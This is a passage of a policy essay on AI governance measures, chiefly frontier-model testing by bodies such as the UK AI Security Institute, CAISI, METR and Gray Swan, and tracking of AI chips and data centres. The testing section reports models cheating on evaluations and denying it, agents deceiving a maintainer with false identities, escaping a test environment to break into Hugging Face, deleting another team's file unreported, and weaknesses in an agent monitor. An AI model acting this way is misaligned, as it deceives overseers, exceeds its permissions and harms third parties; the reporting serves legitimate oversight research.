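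Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*, which addressed a dispute between researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others worried about far more advanced systems. They recommend setting theory aside when the disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and some shared practical problem is urgent. The dispute between the four visions meets both conditions, since it depends partly on how hard alignment is, which nobody may know in time, and legislators are already voting on bills.

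Stix and Maas also argue that a united community has more influence on policy. They contrast a public feud that arguably set back nanotechnology in the early 2000s with the scientists who campaigned against anti-missile systems and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A few historical cases can't establish that unity made the difference. The missile scientists' agreement was also more fully theorised than the kind Stix and Maas recommend, because they shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence works as well as a list of demands.

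A better example is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement that the teams behind two rival essays published in Asterisk in 2025. Kokotajlo and two colleagues expected AI to transform the world within about a decade, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expected slower change, as with electricity or the internet. Several of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none.

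All five supported transparency about safety measures, independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agreed that current AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure on their own. But their reasons differed. For example, all five wanted ways to control AI systems that don't depend on alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan thought such controls would help to manage AI's effects generally, while Kokotajlo's side expected them to fail as systems became increasingly superhuman.

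One of their shared forecasts, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. Fist and colleagues note that by August 2026 AI was regularly making impressive breakthroughs in mathematics, though that is only one field and they don't say how much people helped. The policy recommendations would hold even if the forecast failed, because neither side's case for them depended on it. Still, the statement is mainly evidence that the recommendations are robust across scenarios, because the two sides disagreed about what AI would do and how soon, and didn't try to settle whether the world should aim for a pause, a lead or a balance of power.

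Agreement can also begin with abstract principles. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. The first kind helps people write a constitution, and the second helps them live under it. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) propose something close to a formula. They argue that humanity will realise the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful agency alongside AI systems and a global security architecture keeps rival powers stable enough to make that possible. Most camps could agree to this and still disagree about how to vote on a new data centre, which a supporter of a pause may see as a threat to stability and a supporter of coexistence as a contribution to it.

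Specific measures give more guidance, but people who agree on a measure can still disagree about its details. Supporters of a pause and supporters of an American lead could both vote for incident reporting. Supporters of a pause may want foreign governments to see the reports, so that everyone can tell when a halt is necessary. Supporters of an American lead may want to keep the reports from those governments, because a report on a failure can also reveal what a model can do. The table therefore needs separate rows for reports that stay with one government and reports that rivals can read.

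## Government testing of frontier models

Outside testing is one of the least controversial measures in AI policy. Winter and Bullock include it in their programme, and the two teams in Asterisk agree that auditors should examine AI systems during training as well as at the end. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers run many evaluations themselves, but a company about to release an expensive model has an interest in finding it safe.

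Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Private organisations such as the non-profit METR and the security startup Gray Swan do similar work.

### How an outside test runs

Anyone can question a model that is already on sale, but testers who want to give warning before a release need the developer to give them early access. They may also ask for a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, since refusals can hide what a model can do. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and these companies have given it access and free use of their models. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025, OpenAI also answered an "assurance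 checklist" of questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

The testers then design tasks, such as breaking into a mock company network, which should resemble real dangers closely enough to be informative without harming anyone. The tasks should also stay secret, because a model trained on the answers will score well without having the skill. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private for this reason. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, unveiled a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026).

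Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do. They give it tools, time and many attempts, as a determined attacker would. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds at an attack 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty independent attempts.

Testers also have to read the model's working, because models cheat. The UK institute gave five frontier models a set of cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it afterwards. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have credited these models with skills they might not have. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

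A raw score means little without a human comparison. METR times skilled people on its tasks, then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks that take an expert one hour, 50% of those that take eight hours, and 10% of those that take 64. Its horizon is eight hours, and its odds of success roughly halve each time the task length doubles. Such comparisons get more expensive as models improve, because a task long enough that the model fails may take an expert weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update for METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

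Finally, the testers write a report, and the developer decides whether to add safeguards, delay the release or carry on. In one three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its production systems. METR hasn't verified the repairs, according to a note in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

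### The British institute and its American counterpart

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is a directorate of the science ministry, so it has no separate legal existence. Developers cooperate with it by agreement. Google DeepMind, for example, has signed a research memorandum with it.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
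|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Directorate of the science ministry | Division of the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Developers' participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publication in late 2026 | Still publishes findings | Has stopped publishing its research |

The American figures come from an Associated Press investigation, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The government hired a CAISI director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more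 money and support.

The budgets limit how many people each body can hire. If a qualified tester costs $400,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, $10 million pays for 25 testers and leaves nothing for computing, while $80 million pays for 200. Money alone also can't build a working agency quickly. A body that loses two directors in one year will struggle to recruit, since a specialist with an offer from an AI company has little reason to join an agency that may have a different chief within months.

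The British institute has reported more results. It published a study in *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people. In another study, it found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber abilities as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) describes a British evaluation in which AI agents took unauthorised actions online. In its best-known publication, from September 2025, CAISI judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to be less capable and less secure than American ones.

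The United States has no general requirement for developers to submit their models to federal testers. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack, some weeks after rogue agents had breached several companies. A month later the public still couldn't read the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. California and New York require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, which is a much weaker requirement than letting testers in.

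The Associated Press compared government testing of frontier models with car safety. American regulators crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison fails for unreleased models, which regulators can't buy the way they can buy a car from a dealer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 measuring how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free access to its models.

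*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received the chance to try the models. METR did learn when each one became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Those dates are valuable because a model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it.

Most of the METR team agreed that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks.

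METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. In informal polls, the company's staff gave a far higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. But a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait for computers to run them, and may learn nothing from the results.

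Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

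In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

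METR had been tougher on the previous report, from February. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR showed that a company can publish a defensible sentence that gives readers the wrong impression, and that only someone who had read the private version could have noticed. METR did not show in either case that Anthropic had hidden a disaster.

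### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. Its staff test models after release, so they need much less cooperation from developers than METR did. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring system without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

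OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The developer is a poor guide to how often a particular model cheats, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

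Small differences at the top of the ranking mean little. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, could therefore be due to one or two runs. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained that way.

The tracker also tests safeguards against people who seek help with chemical weapons. A single attempt gets past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time and past Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who tried fifty times would have about a 51% chance of success with the first model and a 95% chance with the second. Real attempts aren't independent, since a safeguard that stops one trick will probably stop it again, so the fifty-attempt estimates are only a rough guide. Still, a buyer who sees only the rate per attempt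 could easily underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

### Who would use the results

Supporters of a pause need an agreed signal for when to stop. Governments are unlikely to halt a profitable industry on suspicion alone, and a test result that rival states both accept would give them a definite reason. Most tests examine a model that already exists, and by then a halt may come too late. Governments would therefore have to set the trigger well below the dangerous level, and testers would have to work fast. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as quickly as before, an eleven-week assessment now spans as much progress as 22 weeks used to. Some supporters of a pause think the evidence is already sufficient and fear that officials will treat every result below the trigger as a reason to wait. They would still need tests to judge whether it was safe to end the halt.

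Under defensive acceleration, governments can use tests to warn defenders roughly how long they have to prepare. If testers find that a closed model released in December can break into a common kind of hospital software, the British estimate of the open-weight gap suggests that anyone will be able to download a similar ability between April and July. Hospitals that are told of the weakness would then have four to seven months to fix it. The Asterisk teams saw a particular role for governments where people outside the AI companies have to build the defences. Buterin's followers may prefer Gray Swan's more dispersed way of finding weaknesses. Its latest public competition drew 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models.

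Outside tests can help a careful company in the lead decide when to start using that lead for safety work. If the lead is only a few months, managers will be tempted to delay. A finding like METR's, that the company may already have passed its own warning threshold, makes delay harder to justify. Supporters of the lead vision would still want to keep the details from rivals. They might also worry about the testers' security, because each outside team with early access gives thieves another way to steal the model.

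Under multipolar coexistence, rivals need a shared measure of each other's AI progress. A state that overestimates a competitor might sabotage a project that posed no threat. But China and the United States have little reason to believe reassuring results from each other's agencies. For both to trust a result, they would have to design the tests together, run them on equipment that neither could tamper with, and share the results. Testing is therefore useful under all four visions, but the camps disagree about who should see the results, as they do with incident reports.

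### Objections and remedies

Publishing test scores can intensify the race that worries many supporters of testing. High scores attract customers and investors, and a rival who learns that something is possible will try to match it. Gray Swan's cheating benchmark avoids most of this because lower scores are better, so companies competing for first place are competing to reduce cheating. For dangerous abilities, testers could publish whether a model has crossed a threshold and give the details only to officials and the people who must build defences. They should also publish a range for the score, because otherwise companies scoring 1.1 and 1.97 could both truthfully report that they were below a threshold of two.

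Good results can also give false assurance. Models may behave differently when they can detect a test. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the Asterisk teams expect misalignment to persist in forms that evaluations often miss. Testers can reduce the danger by presenting a result as a lower bound on what a model can do, giving it an expiry date, and comparing it with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Governments shouldn't let a company drop other safeguards just because its model passed.

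Tests can cause trouble outside the test environment. Anthropic said that during a UK institute test, its model Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Testers who draw out a model's full ability need a sealed network, and they should have to report accidents just as developers do.

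METR's assessment shows how far testers depend on developers. Anthropic gave METR more access than it had expected, but could refuse any request and controlled what the public saw. METR has acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticises redactions. It protected itself as well as it could by keeping control of its conclusions, securing the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, and listing the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work.

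Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. That concern is reasonable, and supporters of a lead and supporters of a pause might both share it. But the public then has to trust METR, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* warns against relying entirely on "institutional faith" where the stakes are high. A law could give government testers the right to read the unredacted evidence under a duty of secrecy. They could then confirm or dispute the published conclusion without revealing how the company trains its models. Access is a bigger obstacle than cost, since half a year of one person's time is a small expense even for CAISI.

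The remaining worry is that governments will use their testers for national competition. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen. A well-funded agency that mainly documented the faults of Chinese models would suit some supporters of an American lead, but it would be useless as a common measure.

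Britain faces a milder version of the problem. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a single package to expand home-grown AI firms and protect the country from threats. The AI Security Institute does have direct access to the top of government. Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records that Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. Publication makes a close relationship with the government less worrying, because outsiders can see what advice ministers received.

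A legal duty to publish, a protected budget and a fixed term for the director would all make a testing body harder to redirect, though fixed terms may not help much in the United States after the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission. Having several testers would be safer than relying on one. If the law gave accredited private auditors and allied institutes the same access as CAISI, others would still have the same evidence if the White House silenced the agency. The Asterisk teams would add a legal safe harbour for independent researchers. These measures would give more people access to secrets, which supporters of a lead will accept only if the auditors protect those secrets as well as the developers do.

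## Tracking AI chips and large data centres

A government can ask to test a model only if it knows that someone is training one. It can find out by watching the hardware, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, running for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. This also gives some warning before a model is finished, which evaluations can rarely do.

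### From the factory to the data centre

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory, since a handful of companies design and make nearly all of them. After that they get harder to follow. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, explained that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is a chance to divert it. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. The true number could be quite different, because researchers extrapolate from the ten or more schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered.

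The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities hid tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert. Hiding trackers may work for a few suspicious shipments, but not for millions of chips.

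Governments can also track the buildings, using a register of large data centres that lists each site's owner, power supply and number of chips. Satellite images offer an independent check, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes them as one way to monitor future agreements. The biggest sites are easy to spot, but Epoch AI, in a passage reposted on Poliverso, warns that many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who rents the computers inside.

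A 100-megawatt site is large by ordinary standards. It can power about 70,000 chips if each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking.

### Checking where a chip is

Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET reviewed five ways of locating a chip: visiting it, having the owner mail it in, inspecting it by video, using inventory software, and geolocation. They found that only physical visits and one kind of geolocation, which times signals to and from the chip, were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had also favoured timing over GPS, which is far more precise but easier to fake.

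In the timing check, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way, the chip must be within 1,500 km, because light covers about 300,000 km a second. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. A cautious regulator would use the larger figure in case a smuggler has a faster radio link.

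A cheat can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows, so the chip can appear further away than it is, but never closer. Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so if the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. A reply after 15 milliseconds could come from China, because light can travel 2,250 km each way in that time, or from Singapore over a slow connection.

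The check also relies on nobody copying the key, since a small device in Singapore with a copy could answer for a chip in Shanghai. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a warning that opponents with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location, and cites CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to show a treaty inspector whether a chip is in a declared building or an undeclared one across the road.

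It is also hard to infer a chip's use from its location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company, or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. It also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale. That objection applies less to occasional checks, which can still reveal that a shipment went to the wrong country.

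The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks. The team would still send inspectors to follow up suspicious results, and there could be many. Suppose regulators track a million chips, smugglers have diverted 500 of them, and 1% of the rest fail to answer in a given month because of repairs or network faults. Regulators would then have about 10,500 silent chips to explain, fewer than 5% of them diverted. Looking for whole shipments that go silent together would be more efficient. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so the agency would need that efficiency.

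### Counting operations, and why thresholds age

The number of chips in a cluster limits how large a model its owner can train in a given time. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the theoretical maximum for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Then 30,000 chips perform 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second, and a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips need only 42 megawatts, so the run would fit inside one of the smaller sites that analysts can overlook.

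In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs of this size to the US government. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 operations.

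A fixed threshold soon goes out of date. California's SB 1047 combined its cost threshold with one of 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller models could be just as dangerous. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model. Its base model used 37 billion parameters (weights) to process each token, or fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the Californian threshold. The 30,000-chip cluster could do that in about three days. *Compute governance 1*, a set of recommendations for the Commerce Department, cites R1 in calling such thresholds a poor proxy for capabilities.

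A fixed threshold for training compute can become too high for one purpose and too low for another. If better algorithms keep cutting the operations needed to reach a particular capability by a factor of three each year, a threshold meant to catch that capability has to fall from 10^26 operations to about 10^25 in two years and about 4 × 10^23 in five. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing four- or fivefold a year, so a threshold that once covered only frontier models soon covers many unremarkable ones as well.

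Besides letting an agency revise the number, lawmakers can add a second test. California's later law, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This exempts small firms from those duties, but it would also exempt a small firm that trained a dangerous model cheaply. Compute thresholds are better for deciding which developers to question than for measuring danger. They are also practical, because a developer knows roughly how many operations it plans to use before it starts training and can report the run in advance.

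### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters build tracking into advanced AI chips. By early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the measures needed to join the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The other two bills would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines. Congress had not yet voted on the package.

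The Act would be less strict than it sounds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the relevant clauses. The Commerce Department would have a year, rather than the original bill's 180 days, to require some "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Timing checks are only one of about four options, and periodic audits are another. Rehman objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections can be, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years, since the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

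Commerce could move faster than these maximum times. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several checks the government could put in place in about a year.

The chip industry has given different accounts of whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's private reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's representatives never put this in writing, and the company didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

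The company's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to customers who refuse. The software relies on signed reports that are available only on Nvidia's two latest generations of chips, so older ones will be harder to track.

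### The verification figures in Plan A

A treaty needs a nearly complete count of AI chips, whereas export enforcement can succeed by catching a few large smuggling rings. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects a count by the United States and China to cover 98.5% of existing chips. Giant data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors would trace the other chips through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and similar companies. The two governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres that both could audit, and send new chips straight there from the factory. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for monitoring what happens inside these data centres would take one to two years to develop.

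Part of that equipment could be cheap. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that devices to copy the traffic between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the centre's upfront cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. An inspector could pick some of the recorded outputs at random, rerun the declared model on a trusted computer and check whether the results match. But a secret training run mostly shows up in the traffic between the chips, which is far heavier. The estimate doesn't include taps on that internal traffic, which Cankaya thinks would probably have to be phased in.

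The missing 1.5% also matters, because a country with two million chips could hide 30,000 of them, enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 96 days. The AI Futures Project says such a programme would need more than a decade to become dangerous, but that depends on how quickly algorithms improve in secret and on the hidden share being that small.

Smuggling gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. If inspectors found none of the 450,000 smuggled chips, those chips alone would make up 1.5% of a stock of 30 million, and China probably has far fewer chips than that, which would make the share higher. Inspectors would find some of them, since many must be in large data centres. But customer records are least useful for chips whose buyers lied to get them, and if the Chinese government meant to cheat, it would have no reason to supply the missing names.

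The estimate of one to two years for the equipment is hard to judge because so few people are working on it. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, says the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty signed today would probably require governments to shut data centres down and send inspectors to confirm that they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work. The delay is therefore worse for Plan A, which relies on AI development continuing under supervision, than for a complete halt.

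Even with good equipment, people still have to make some decisions. If a count comes up 2,000 chips short, someone has to decide whether a clerk made a mistake or the other side has a hidden project. Officials whose careers depend on the deal will be tempted to conclude that it was a mistake.

### What each vision would do with the information

An international pause can't work without tracking, because each country would have to take its rival's word that it had stopped. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) distinguishes methods that a country can use alone, such as satellites, from those that need the other side's cooperation, such as inspections. Supporters of a pause have good reason to start keeping records before there is a treaty, since a chip sold today without a record may be very hard to find in 2030. The Chip Security Act would allow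 but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make the record compulsory, partly for use in a future treaty. An American record would still leave out the chips that Huawei makes and sells in China.

Supporters of a lead want tracking mainly to stop smuggling, but they also have a commercial argument. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy partner of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, argues that without location checks BIS must either restrict exports so broadly that buyers turn to Chinese chips or approve more exports and let smugglers divert many of them. With the checks, it says, American companies could safely sell more chips abroad. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that an executive at a reseller with a base in Malaysia said his company would adopt Nvidia's software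 if it helped customers get approval.

Foreign buyers may see built-in controls differently, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the question of whether these controls will preserve global trust in American technology. Customers could switch to untracked chips if they can get ones of similar quality. For now, the threat to American sales is limited because Huawei makes far fewer chips and they are less efficient.

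Under multipolar coexistence, rivals would use tracking to confirm that neither is pulling far ahead. MAIM, which relies on deterrence by sabotage, also requires each side to know where the other's large data centres are. But equal numbers of chips don't guarantee parity. The two sides would have to convert their chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and even then a side whose algorithms were a year ahead could do about three times as much with the same hardware. Tracking that only the United States controls does little to support multipolar coexistence. China already regards the chip bills as hostile, and it protested in July when US lawmakers moved to add them to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

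Advocates of defensive acceleration have the most reason to fear tracking. With a register of everyone who has powerful computers, a government knows whom to license, tax or raid, and whoever keeps the register gains power. The CAIS Action Fund replies that timing checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That is fair for a timing check alone, which reveals a chip's identity and rough distance but not what it is computing. It is less reassuring once someone combines the results with sales records and data from the servers.

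A register can also help thieves find valuable models and help an enemy choose targets. Satellites already show the largest sites, so the added danger comes from listing smaller ones and details such as floor plans and power connections. Governments could lower the risk by encrypting each entry separately before handing over the register, so that inspectors could check one site without learning about the others. When inspectors spotted a suspicious building, they would ask the government to unlock its entry. If it had no entry, they would have found an undeclared site.

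### How the design changes the verdict

The ratings below are rough judgements about five versions of tracking, and readers who rank the dangers differently will want to change some of them.

| Design | Pause | Defence | Lead | Coexistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips, results kept by one government | Some help | Tolerable | Strong help | Little help |
| Register of large sites, shared with rivals | Essential | Tolerable if sealed | Some harm | Strong help |
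| Register of every AI chip | Strong help | Serious harm | Little extra help | Little extra help |
| Remote shut-off controlled by one government | Little help | Serious harm | Helps if buyers accept it | Serious harm |
| Remote shut-off under joint control | Strong help | Divides supporters | Serious harm | Some help |

Supporters of a lead and supporters of a pause disagree about sharing the data. A rival who knows the size of a company's new cluster can estimate the size of its next model. Governments could postpone the disagreement by keeping their registers private for now, in a format that a treaty body could check later. They would need to agree early on what counts as a site and how to identify a chip, because merging two incompatible registers during a crisis would be slow.

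It is harder to decide how small a cluster the register should include. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which is two ordinary AI servers and well within the reach of a university department. Sixteen such chips would need almost 500 years to complete 10^26 operations, but if algorithms improved threefold each year for five years, they could match the results of that run in about two years. A developer could also evade a higher limit by linking many small clusters. Supporters of a pause therefore have a real reason to want small clusters on the register, but supporters of defensive acceleration also have a real reason to refuse, because independent researchers and small firms use them. A register limited to sites with several thousand chips would cover most of today's frontier training and exempt these users, but it would need a fixed date for reviewing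 the limit.

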